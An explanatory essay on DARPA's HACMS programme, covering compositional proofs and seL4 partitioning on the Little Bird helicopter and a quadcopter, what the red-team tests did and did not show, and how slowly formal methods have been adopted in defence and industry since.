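The team used AGREE to check Little Bird's handling of a NATO standard, STANAG 4586, under which several ground stations can communicate with one aircraft. Each station has a level of authority that determines which commands it may give. One property in Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, is that the aircraft accepts a navigation command only at level 4. A much simplified version needs two components:

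| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption | Nothing about messages from the radio | Every message it passes on is authentic |
| Authority check | Every message it receives is authentic | It passes on a navigation command only if it received that command and the sender has level 4 |

The authority check needs its assumption because a forged message could name any sender. The architecture adds two facts: the authority check receives messages only from decryption, and the flight computer receives commands only from the authority check. For any message m, the property to prove is

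if the flight computer receives m and m is a navigation command, then m is authentic and its sender has level 4.

Suppose a navigation command m reaches the flight computer. It must have come from the authority check. Everything the check receives comes from decryption, which guarantees that its output is authentic, so the check's assumption holds and its guarantee applies. The check therefore received m, and the sender has level 4. Since m came from decryption, it is also authentic, which completes the proof.

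A programmer can rewrite either component without affecting this argument, as long as the new version meets the same contract. But if a designer connects the WiFi directly to the flight computer, the proof fails and AGREE produces a counterexample, such as a forged command that arrives by the new route.

The result is only as strong as the evidence for each contract. AGREE takes the guarantees of the smallest components as given, so engineers have to establish them another way, possibly only by careful testing. The argument also depends on seL4 and the generated configuration to make the two facts about the architecture true of the finished system.

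The example also leaves out timing. A station could lose its level 4 authority after the check has approved its command but before the flight computer receives it. The Little Bird model therefore specified when each component could start and finish running, and some of its guarantees set a limit on delay.

### What the team proved about the whole vehicle

According to Fisher and colleagues, the aircraft team proved three properties of the quadcopter in the first phase:

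- It is memory safe, so attackers cannot use errors such as buffer overflows against it.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
- Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches it eventually has its effect on the motor controller.

A quadcopter that ignored every message would satisfy the second property, so the third is also needed. The third property covers only messages that arrive, because no software can stop an attacker from jamming the radio. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so the property alone does not show that the aircraft responds in time to avoid a wall.

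These results do not amount to one machine-checked proof covering everything on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of security and that people had informally connected the security analysis to the proofs about code. Fisher's public claim was also limited. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes her as saying that the systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks", in a report whose headline went much further, *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*.

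The quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code at the end of the first phase. It is easy to read this as eight times the size of seL4 with the same kind of proof, but much of the code was written in Ivory or generated by the tools, and had only the weaker guarantees that these provide. By the end of the programme, the software on the two aircraft had very different kinds of evidence behind it:

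| Software | Evidence |
|---|---|
| seL4 | Functional correctness, for some versions |
| Little Bird's geofence | Functional correctness |
| eChronos | Proofs of particular properties of its code |
| Ivory code for flight and communication | No memory errors |
| Network software on the mission computer | Careful programming in C |
| Linux and the camera software | None, so seL4 confined them to a partition |

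DARPA's plans for 2013, set out in its budget request, included proofs of full functional correctness for the control software of selected vehicles as well as for the core operating system. For most of the flight software, the team settled for a language that excluded only certain errors. This was probably a sensible choice, since attackers often use such errors to break into computers and the method worked on far more code.

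Even seL4's proofs did not fully cover the versions on the vehicles. To run Linux as a guest, the quadcopter apparently needed the hypervisor version for 32-bit Arm, which has no integrity proof. The real-time extensions that the team added in the third phase had no proof at the time either. Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept it, the kernel there probably had no complete proof during HACMS, because the 2018 article lists current proofs only for Arm. The vehicles still benefited from a kernel whose design and much of whose code had been verified, but nobody had proved that the versions that flew kept Linux isolated.

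### Retrofitting Little Bird

Boeing could not start from scratch with Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that had flown autonomously for years. Boeing's engineers instead changed its software in stages, an approach that John Launchbury, a DARPA programme manager, called a "seismic security retrofit". Builders can protect an old house from earthquakes by strengthening its foundations and reattaching the house to them, and the engineers did something similar with the mission computer.

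First, they put seL4 underneath the existing system and ran all of it, including Linux, in one virtual machine. This was working by March 2014, more than a year before the quadcopter's demonstration with seL4. The step was meant to make the next change possible. It did not make the helicopter any safer, because an attacker who broke into Linux still controlled everything Linux had controlled before.

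The engineers then divided the software between partitions. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account, in which camera-based navigation and communication with the ground station each ran in a separate virtual machine, and a small separate component let them share the network. The engineers kept the connections between partitions as few and narrow as they could, since each one is a possible route for an attack. More partitions would have given stronger isolation, but would also have required more redesign and slowed communication between them.

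Next, the engineers replaced the most important virtual machine with components that ran directly on seL4. They wrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added components for authentication and for checking levels of authority. This removed Linux from the path between the ground station and the flight computer. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine because the extra protection did not justify the work of rewriting it.

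Finally, they examined what an attacker could do from each remaining weak point. The network component was ordinary C code and might contain a flaw, but an attacker who controlled it could only alter or insert network traffic, and could not produce a valid command without the encryption keys. The camera could also supply false data, so the mission software checked the data before using it.

Little Bird flew with the modified mission computer in July 2015, 18 months earlier than DARPA had planned. Fisher and colleagues report that the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. Boeing engineers from both the defence business and the research division did the work, with some support from the researchers. This is good evidence that engineers who had not invented the tools could use them, though the same project was paying the inventors to help. The final report lists device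 drivers, support for old code, long build times and debugging among the difficulties.

The method works best when a security property follows from which components can communicate. If the property depends on many large components behaving correctly, isolating them is not enough, and somebody still has to verify them. The same problem arises when the connections change while the system is running.

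### Geofencing and the third phase

In the third phase, the engineers worked on Little Bird's flight computer. Its software had grown from 20,000 lines of C to about 40,000 when Boeing moved it to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system. The engineers used Ivory to rewrite the input and output software and the outer control loops, which guide the aircraft along its course. They kept VxWorks because of the helicopter's particular hardware. VxWorks had no formal proof, but they accepted this because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer.

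Both aircraft also got a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. It responds the same way whether a hacker or an ordinary bug is responsible, so a small component can limit the damage done by a much larger body of unverified code. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the functional correctness of two new Little Bird components, the geofence and one that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. They add that seL4 protected these components from tampering, so the components presumably ran on the mission computer. A geofence still needs accurate position data to enforce the boundary.

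This phase also covered attacks from inside the vehicle, such as malware that a maintenance worker installs or that a supplier hides in a camera. Authenticating radio messages does not protect against these attacks. The contractors also began studying during this phase how other military systems could use their methods.

### The ground vehicles

The ground team also had a research vehicle, the GVR-Bot robot from the US Army's vehicle research centre, and a military one, a Heavy Equipment Transporter. This large army truck had a kit that let it drive itself. In both, software based on seL4 replaced the existing systems or ran alongside them. Trustworthy Systems announced in November 2015, after seL4 had flown on Little Bird, that the kernel would be used on the ground vehicles.

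The ground team focused more on developers without expertise in formal methods. It built tools for combining components with different levels of assurance, so that a flaw in a weaker component could not damage a stronger one. The tools also generated much of the code for the stronger components.

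## What the attack tests showed

The HACMS red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle in its original state. After the researchers rebuilt the software, the red team failed to break into the aircraft in the tests that ended the first two phases. The team still found flaws in the final vehicles in 2017 and reported them that year in Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project*.

Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory, led the red team under its own contract. A company called Assured Information Security carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University contributed a program for checking mathematical models of software.

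### The tests and their results

| Test | What the attackers had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, every vehicle | The vehicles, documents and source code | 6 weeks | Serious vulnerabilities in all of them |
| Phase 1 quadcopter | All source code and design documents, wireless attacks only | 6 weeks | No break-in |
| Phase 2 quadcopter and Little Bird | The same, plus administrator control of Linux | 6 weeks | No remote break-in, no escape from the Linux partition |
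| Little Bird, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | One flight | Some subsystems compromised, safe flight unaffected |
| Quadcopter, April 2017 | Access to Linux over WiFi | One demonstration | Unprotected version hijacked, protected version not |
| Quadcopter at DEF CON, August 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | No success, according to Heiser |

In the baseline test, the attackers took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, because the manufacturer had probably cared more about keeping the aircraft controllable than about security. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attackers broke into Little Bird in 2013 and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

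After the phase 1 test, one of DARPA's own experts in this kind of attack said the rebuilt quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". Only about 80 per cent of its navigation between GPS waypoints worked, so it did slightly less than the original and had less software to attack.

The red team did find a weakness in an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. An attacker could record a genuine message and resend it later. Draper Laboratory does not date the discovery, so it may not have come from the six-week test. The flaw does not contradict the proof that the quadcopter discards unauthenticated messages, because a recorded message can still carry valid authentication.

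The attackers began phase 2 with administrator control of Linux, as if they had already broken into the camera software. Everyone expected Linux to have flaws, so this starting point let the attackers spend their time on the harder problem of getting out of the partition. In one attack, they destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight continued normally.

Near the end of the third phase, on 9 February 2017, Little Bird flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, while malware attacked its mission computer from the camera software and from a USB stick. The safety pilot did not touch the controls. McKenna (2017) reports in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* that, in the unprotected design, the USB malware disabled the camera guiding the helicopter and forced the crew to abandon the mission. In the rebuilt version,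 Boeing had put the data-logging software and the camera software in separate partitions, and the malware did not get past the data-logging software.

Two months later, the aircraft team staged the same attack on two versions of the quadcopter's software. The attackers hijacked the unprotected version and landed it in "hostile territory". The protected version resisted that attack and another. Rockwell Collins acknowledges that the unprotected version had a vulnerability in how it confined Linux, so the demonstration showed how much damage such a flaw can do, but not how often ordinary software has one.

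The last test was a public one. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that DARPA had taken the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference, on 6 August and invited people there to attack it. He wrote that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". Heiser was hardly a neutral observer, and in his short notice he didn't give the rules, the duration or the number of attackers. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of security if few people tried or they had little time, so without those details the result adds little to the earlier tests.

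### Flaws in the final vehicles

In the final assessment, the red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components. The vulnerabilities it did find came from other sources.

Some specifications did not match what people wanted. The attackers got one aircraft to violate its geofence, and they found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modelled how quickly it could slow down. Even a geofence with a correct proof can fail like this if the specification is wrong. Draper Laboratory does not identify the aircraft. If it was Little Bird, the finding qualifies the claim by Fisher and colleagues that neither the maintenance malware nor the malicious camera could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. However, a different attack may have caused the violation.

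The results for communications security were worse. For nearly every critical weakness the red team had found in the original vehicles, it found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the new ones. HACMS had excluded many aspects of communications security early on, and nobody had claimed to have proved the cryptography secure. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that the attackers could no longer get in. Published accounts of the attackers' failure mostly concern the first two phases and the kinds of attack the programme covered. Draper Laboratory's summary leaves the details to separate assessment reports and does not explain what an attacker could have achieved with each vulnerability.

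The red team also found that people who were not experts in the tools sometimes misunderstood what the tools guaranteed. They could then build an insecure system while believing that a proof protected it.

These findings contradict headlines about a "hack-proof" drone. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins also overstated the result in 2017 when, according to McKenna, he told reporters that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The project's final report, with Cofer as first author, claims only that the tools produce software "provably secure against many classes of cyber-attack". The red team's results support this narrower claim.

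### How strong the evidence is

The comparison with the baseline is the most convincing evidence. The same red team had succeeded against the original vehicles, so a lack of skill does not explain its later failures. By then it also knew the vehicles better. It could read the results of the developers' analyses, so the developers could not rely on secrecy. The red team's published criticisms suggest it was free to report bad news.

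But the attackers were also helping the developers, and Cofer and colleagues call them "friendly adversaries". The aircraft team had drawn its security requirements from public lists of known attacks and common weaknesses. The vehicles were therefore best prepared for this red team's methods and for well-known attacks, and a new team might have found other weaknesses.

Six weeks is also a short time. Suppose that a team takes T weeks on average to find a usable flaw, and that its chance of finding one is the same every week. The probability that it finds nothing in six weeks is

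e^(−6/T).

If T is 12 weeks, the team has a 61 per cent chance of missing a flaw that is there. That chance falls to 5 per cent only when T is about two weeks. A fruitless six-week attack is therefore good evidence against flaws that are easy to find, but weak evidence against those that a foreign intelligence service might find in a year.

The tests covered only a few vehicles. They also left out attacks on hardware and attacks that needed physical access, although an enemy who captures a drone can take it apart. The phase 3 demonstrations partly filled this gap with the infected USB stick.

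The red team also tried to check some of the developers' code mathematically. In the example that Draper Laboratory describes in detail, the team proved that a two-task program for blinking an LED switched it on and off only as specified. The team also checked that the design of Galois' Tower language prevented certain concurrency errors, using the numbers of tasks and variables in some example programs. This independent work was useful, but far too small to confirm the claims about a whole aircraft.

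The most important omission from the tests was a control group. DARPA did not pay another team US$18 million to secure the same aircraft without proofs, although that money could have bought a great deal of testing, code review and redesign. The tests therefore measured the combined effect of everything the researchers had changed.

### Which ingredient did the work

The phase 1 result cannot have depended on seL4, because the quadcopter did not yet run it. The original aircraft had obeyed commands from unauthorised senders, and ordinary authentication would have prevented much of that. The new software also accepted only a small set of messages, and the Ivory language ruled out memory errors.

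Whether using Ivory counts as proof depends partly on how proof is defined. The compiler for such a language automatically checks every program against simple rules. Fisher and colleagues rank this kind of checking among the formal methods that take the least effort and give the weakest guarantees. Cofer and colleagues name Rust as another language with similar aims, so a manufacturer can now get much of the same protection without hiring anyone to write proofs.

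From phase 2 onwards, the visible protection came mostly from separation. The attackers controlled Linux, and the kernel confined them to the Linux partition. An unverified kernel would have produced the same result if it had no flaw that they could find in six weeks, and the kernel versions on the aircraft did not have complete proofs of isolation. A proof gives a reason to expect the partition to hold against attacks that nobody has tried. The April 2017 demonstration showed why this matters, since one flaw in the isolation left the unprotected quadcopter completely compromised.

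The pattern of flaws in the final vehicles is better evidence that the formal methods helped. The verified components were free of the errors the methods were supposed to exclude, while serious weaknesses remained in communications, where the developers had claimed no proof. But communications security was largely outside the programme and probably received less work of every kind, which may partly explain the difference.

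A better experiment would start with one vehicle and build several versions of it:

- one with authentication added
- one that also uses a memory-safe language
- one that also has partitions, enforced by a good unverified kernel
- one with the same partitions, enforced by a fully verified kernel
- one from a team with the same budget that may use any method except proof

The organisers would randomly assign several independent red teams to each version and record how long each successful attack took. The teams would need the source code, so the organisers could not hide which version each team had.

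Such an experiment could probably measure the value of authentication and separation, but the value of the kernel's proof would be harder to measure. If a six-week attack on the unverified kernel succeeds half the time, five teams have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If it succeeds one time in ten, the organisers need 29 teams for a 95 per cent chance. A good unverified kernel might well be that hard to break. Comparing records of the flaws found over many years in verified and unverified kernel code is a cheaper way to measure the proof's value.

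### Harmful commands from an authorised sender

The HACMS aircraft team treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate. Cofer and colleagues admit that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". A vehicle could therefore satisfy every message property the team had proved and still obey a saboteur at the ground station.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used flight-control programs. One drone would open its parachute while still climbing, contrary to the documentation. Another accepted settings that were each within their permitted range but together could make it crash. In a third case, a drone began to follow waypoints from an earlier mission that its pilot thought were gone. All of these commands were in the correct format,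 so a check on format and authentication would have let them through.

The researchers did not test the HACMS vehicles, which accepted fewer kinds of message and might not obey the same commands. They write that HACMS did not consider such attacks. This is a little unfair, because its developers chose not to restrict what a military operator could do. The geofence should also stop some harmful commands, such as an order to leave the permitted area. But the criticism of the proved properties is correct, because none of them distinguishes a sensible command from a disastrous one.

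Amorim and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each command against rules about its values, its place in the sequence of commands and the state of the aircraft. seL4 separates the network software from the monitor and the flight software, so an attacker who takes over the network software cannot bypass the checks. In their test, the monitor detected all three kinds of attack, but they had designed its rules with those attacks in mind, and no outside team tried to defeat it.

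The researchers also ran the system only in simulation. With PX4, separating the network software increased the average message delay from about 1 to 6.7 milliseconds, and the monitor added another quarter of a millisecond. They considered the aircraft still reliably controllable and thought a more careful implementation would reduce the delay.

The rules also restrict legitimate users. A skilled pilot might open the parachute when the documentation forbids it, to slow down and avoid a head-on crash, and the monitor would block that command as well as the saboteur's. The researchers leave it to engineers to adjust the rules to their pilots' experience and the security they need.

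## Who adopted the results

Eight years after HACMS ended, DARPA was still trying to persuade the armed forces to use its results. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), strong defences need "urgent, broader adoption" of formal methods, even though many of the agency's tools have already "transitioned" to the services. A transition is DARPA's word for the passage of a research result into use. It can mean that a service is still developing a tool or that people use the tool every day, so a count of transitions shows little about how much anyone relies on them. Adoption is easier to judge on a scale of five depths:

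- a study, in which somebody evaluates the methods
- a demonstration, in which engineers get them working on a real or realistic system
- a product that a company sells and supports
- a fielded system, which people rely on in their ordinary work
- a requirement in a contract or standard, which suppliers have to meet

Most of the known cases since 2017 are studies and demonstrations, and governments paid for most of them.

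### Military studies and demonstrations

Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that in the last phase researchers began working with other vehicles and prospective users, to show that the results did not depend on the quadcopter and Little Bird. Rockwell Collins won a contract to use the technologies to support US Navy programmes. It had already demonstrated them on drones and a soldier's vision helmet, according to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work*. The contract is evidence that work for the Navy began, but not that any ship or aircraft entered service with the software.

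Fisher credits the success of HACMS with prompting Congress to include section 1657(c)(3) in the defence authorisation act for 2019. The clause required the Defense Department to study the methods developed under HACMS and similar programmes, but did not oblige anyone to buy them.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a 2025 case study, also lists satellites and self-driving convoy trucks as successful applications. The trucks may include the Heavy Equipment Transporter from HACMS. DARPA does not say whether any of these satellites or trucks went into service with the new software, so they count here as demonstrations.

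DARPA also paid for several follow-on programmes. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, an article for the Army's acquisition staff, summarise their aims:

- Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) developed tools for designing resistance to attack into a system from the start.
- Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) automates the evaluation of evidence that certifiers need.
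- SafeDocs produced tools that check the data entering and leaving a system.
- Assured Micropatching repairs embedded software whose source code is no longer available.
- Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) is meant to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

seL4 is central to the work of Collins Aerospace, as Rockwell Collins is now called, on CASE and PROVERS. The seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025* (2025) says that the same team went from HACMS to CASE, where it worked on verified ways to configure and start systems based on seL4. For PROVERS, Hardin (2025) lists UNSW and Proofcraft among its partners, along with three American universities and DornerWorks, an engineering company.

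As in HACMS, the PROVERS team has one platform for all the researchers and one for the manufacturer. DornerWorks is building the open platform, and Collins has the restricted one, the mission computer of a small drone that the Army launches from a tube (Collins Aerospace, 2024). Collins's engineers began by adding seL4 without changing the existing source code, as Boeing's had on Little Bird. In later phases, Collins plans to choose between one virtual machine and several and to move to different hardware, according to slides from Collins Aerospace (2025).

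In 2024 the Army tried formal methods on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, as part of the Assured Micropatching programme. Mills and two colleagues report that a red team that got into the system could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. Yet they call the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". All three had worked with DARPA and were arguing for formal methods, so they had no obvious reason to play down those successes.

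### The Capstone and the Accelerator

DARPA responded in 2025 by sharing the cost of trying the tools on weapons already in service. Each project in its Resilient Software Systems Capstone lasts about 24 months and records how much security improved, what the work cost, how long it took and how much expertise it needed. The findings will go into a guide for other programmes. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics, as the first platform. The Army was considering an entire line of acquisitions instead of one vehicle, and the Navy and NASA were also planning projects.

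The Air Force is interested mainly in speed. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. DARPA's tools build models of what existing code does, check them while developers are still working, and produce some of the evidence that certifiers ask for. The seL4 team, by contrast, designed its code and proof together. A good result on the Reaper would therefore be stronger evidence for the cheaper tools for old code than for full proof.

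The Reaper is also a favourable case. The Air Force team picked it because the technical and cultural barriers were lower than elsewhere, so success there would be weak evidence that the methods would work on harder programmes, while failure would be a bad sign for all of them. The aircraft may also have little time to benefit. In July 2026 the Air Force and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a programme to replace the MQ-9A Reaper, according to Defense Daily's *Degree Of Survivability Key Question For DIU/USAF MMA Program*. The Air Force engineer in charge of the Reaper work had expected later programmes to reuse the methods, and that reuse now matters more.

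The Accelerator is a set of smaller projects lasting 18 months. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* explains that the Accelerator gives seed money to developers of formal methods tools who find a defence contractor to work with. A red team attacks the contractor's system, the developers apply their tools, and a red team attacks again. Like HACMS, this compares the system before and after the tools are applied, without a control group.

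DARPA does not appear to have published results from either scheme by early October 2026, and few were due. The Reaper project should run until about mid-2027. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* gives 5 November 2025 as the deadline for Accelerator proposals, so even a project that started that day would not finish before May 2027.

Shull (2026), the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, makes two broader claims in the presentation *Provable Security*. He reports "over 20 successful transitions" to acquisition programmes, and he cites a 2025 assessment of one product that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. He names neither the programmes nor the product and gives no figures for the benefits. Twenty transitions could fit the Army authors' description if most were small, but outsiders cannot judge their size without the programmes'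 names.

### Products and deployments

The best evidence that people outside research rely on seL4 comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government and public on computer security. It began studying the kernel in 2016. In its own summary of a September 2026 talk, published in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the NCSC refers to "real world deployments" and to several products and systems it had worked on over the previous few years, but does not name the products. The NCSC has also spent money on the kernel. Proofcraft's company news page, *2026* (2026), credits it with continued support for the security proofs on 64-bit Arm.

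Another abstract from the same conference describes work by Galois and DornerWorks to verify a network driver for "a deployed system" that uses seL4. It also does not name the system. Security agencies and their suppliers have good reasons for secrecy, but nobody can therefore tell from public evidence how many such systems exist or how much they depend on the kernel.

Kry10 sells an operating system built on seL4 and has written a safety manual for customers who need certification. By its own account, the company is building systems for a wide range of government and commercial partners. Kry10 and Proofcraft also have research funding from Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency for cyber security research, for a version of seL4 that uses several processor cores.

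Other companies are still testing seL4. ABB, which makes protection and control equipment for energy and transport, evaluated it as a way to run safety-critical functions and less important services on the same computer. Its engineer promised to discuss limitations and open problems as well as lessons learned. DornerWorks put seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small robot that soldiers and police throw into dangerous places. The ordinary robot is in use, but the seL4 version is a demonstration.

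MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory have built a satellite software platform on seL4. DornerWorks is adding a virtual machine that can hold a satellite's entire old program, so that developers can move applications out of it one at a time. ARSENAL, an Army-related project, has reached the proof-of-concept stage with robot software for ground vehicles.

The evidence for adoption by carmakers is weaker. In 2022 Heiser called electric and autonomous cars the most active area for seL4, but he was chairman of the seL4 Foundation, and "active" could mean anything from an early evaluation to mass production. Proofcraft calls the real-time version of seL4 indispensable for uses such as cars, and in 2022 that version had no complete proof. A researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE puts the number of cars with BlackBerry's QNX, a commercial microkernel, at over 275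 million. Carmakers evidently value what a microkernel does, but this figure is not evidence that they would pay extra for proof.

The Secure Systems Research Center in the United Arab Emirates, often mentioned as a foreign user of seL4, made a research agreement with UNSW in 2022. iTnews described it as a project to let virtual machines share devices safely, with phones and drones as possible uses. The centre belongs to an institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government. HENSOLDT Cyber's payments to the Sydney group show commercial interest in the kernel, but do not show that customers used it.

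Some of DARPA's other tools have found wider use than its vehicles. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders* (2025) reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives use tools from the portfolio that includes SafeDocs and Assured Micropatching. Software that checks documents is easier to adopt than a kernel because users don't have to rebuild the rest of their system around it.

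| Case | Depth | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS clause in the 2019 defence act | Study | Fisher |
| ABB control equipment | Study | ABB |
| UAE research centre | Research project | iTnews |
| Army tube-launched drone | Demonstration in progress | Collins Aerospace |
| MRZR vehicle | Demonstration | Army and DARPA staff |
| Throwbot 3 | Demonstration | DornerWorks |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Trial on a weapon in service | DARPA and the Air Force |
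| Kry10's operating system | Product | Kry10 |
| Tools at NASA and the National Archives | In use | DARPA |
| NCSC projects | Fielded, but unnamed | NCSC |
| Cars | Unclear | Heiser |

This list probably makes adoption look smoother than it was. Companies announce partnerships but seldom announce when they drop a component, so abandoned projects are hard to find. The most visible withdrawal was by a sponsor, CSIRO, which gave up the Sydney group in 2021.

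### Requirements in contracts and standards

A requirement would do most to create demand, since suppliers could no longer save money by leaving assurance out. In its report on the defence authorisation bill for 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into production. The strategy was still a draft in May 2026. Shull asked his audience how the government should describe such requirements, monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded. A contracting officer needs all three answers before putting formal methods into a contract.

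Shull's draft proposes five levels, each with something a contractor could deliver:

| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs wherever data enters |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats |

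seL4's proofs belong at level 5, and most of the flight software that the HACMS team wrote in Ivory would reach level 3. The scheme lets a programme start cheaply and buy more assurance where it needs it. In the same month, DARPA's *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026) invited suggestions for matching levels like these to missions and budgets. The Orange Book also had graded levels, and most manufacturers stayed near the bottom, so a new ladder could easily have the same result unless contracts demand the higher rungs.

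Technology chiefs from defence companies supported tougher standards at meetings with the Pentagon in 2024 and 2025. Such a standard would protect careful contractors from cheaper rivals, though it is easy to support one before its cost is known. In September 2026 the Pentagon issued an instruction on software for all its components. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* lists automated testing, inventories of software parts and security review of AI-generated code among the instruction's provisions, but not formal methods, so the instruction probably does not make them a central requirement.

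The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products and will apply in full from December 2027. A product that follows one of the Act's official technical standards is presumed to comply. June Andronick, who runs both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions to the draft standard for operating systems, under which formal verification would establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. She reported that all three were accepted, although the standard was not yet final.

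The standard lists the additions as "mitigations", or ways to address its security requirements. They therefore probably give verified kernels official credit without forcing other manufacturers to verify theirs. Under the earlier draft, the developers of a verified kernel would also have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors that their proof had already ruled out.

### What slowed adoption

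Shull and DARPA both describe a lack of skills as a major obstacle. Shull finds too few experts in government and industry. DARPA's 2025 case study says that engineers face a steep learning curve and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. The HACMS red team had already found that people without this expertise misunderstood what the tools guaranteed.

seL4 also does very little by itself. A manufacturer needs drivers, file systems and network software, and few of these have proofs. Many companies use proprietary hardware for which only an old driver in C exists. That was the position of the customer whose network driver Galois verified. To do it, the engineers had to work out a formal model of the device from the data sheet for a similar Intel one. Researchers at UNSW warn that data sheets are often wrong or incomplete, and are trying to derive such models from the circuit designs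 instead. That works only if the designs are available.

Some obstacles to adoption were in the kernel. Until June 2026, a system that relied on seL4's confidentiality proof had to follow one timetable, compiled into the kernel, for as long as it was running. This was a problem for virtual machines, which need long turns on the processor while they start but short turns afterwards so that the system responds quickly. Proofcraft then added and verified a way to switch between timetables. The start-up code is also awkward on modern x86 servers, because it is written for a processor mode that those machines have already left by the time the kernel starts.

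Certification creates a circular problem, which a panel at the 2026 seL4 conference set out to discuss. Nobody invests in better tools and training for formal verification without a market, the market does not grow unless regulators require verification, and regulators will not require it while the tools and training are immature. Governments could break the circle by funding the tools first, as DARPA has mostly done, or by requiring proof first, which is closer to what the Orange Book tried.

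Shull and the Air Force engineer on the Reaper project both call it a misperception that formal methods need huge investments, but the Pentagon has not yet shown that they are right. Shull's list of future work includes defining how to compare the cost-effectiveness of formal methods with that of other ways to secure software, and the projects that should supply the data run until 2028. It was therefore reasonable for a programme manager to want figures before committing money.

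Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, who earlier set up the British government's formal methods team, says the remaining obstacles are "largely self-inflicted" because researchers promised too much, built tools that are painful to use, and stayed in the laboratory instead of helping customers with systems that keep changing. He has a product to sell, but there are examples of DARPA promising too much. At its 2025 colloquium, the agency's deputy director announced "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". Mills and colleagues repeat a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, without explaining how the agency arrived at it.

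### Did military buying build civilian skills?

In their 2017 article, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards hoped that military procurement would build skills in formal methods that people would later apply to civilian products. This would require the armed forces to demand the methods when they buy equipment, contractors to train or hire people to meet that demand, and those people or their tools to then reach civilian companies.

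The first step has barely begun, since in 2026 the Pentagon was still asking how to write the requirement. DARPA's money did build skills, but through research contracts. The team at Collins has kept working on these methods since HACMS, and Galois verified its network driver with CN, a Cambridge tool that improved greatly during PROVERS. Dehnel-Wild's move to Kry10 shows that expertise can pass from the public sector to a company, though he came from a government and not from one of its suppliers.

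So far, more of the expertise seems to be moving from civilian industry to defence. Darren Cofer of Collins, who led the HACMS aircraft team's final report, wrote in a summary for a 2026 research workshop, CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, that big technology companies were using formal methods successfully at scale while "barriers remain" in defence and aerospace. DARPA invited Amazon Web Services to describe its experience with the methods at the 2025 colloquium, and Shull wants to recruit specialists who have made them work commercially. Amazon had its own reasons to adopt the methods and did not need military buyers to create the skills. The 2017 hope that military demand would build those skills for civilian industry has not been properly tested, because the procurement it depended on never came.

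### A long delay or a missing market?

Slow adoption need not mean failure. Years passed between the NCSC's first look at seL4 and the deployments it now describes. Some of the versions that manufacturers want were not verified to the level of the original until 2026, so an engineer who rejected seL4 in 2018 might reasonably choose it in 2028. Dehnel-Wild also expects AI tools to make formal methods much easier to adopt.

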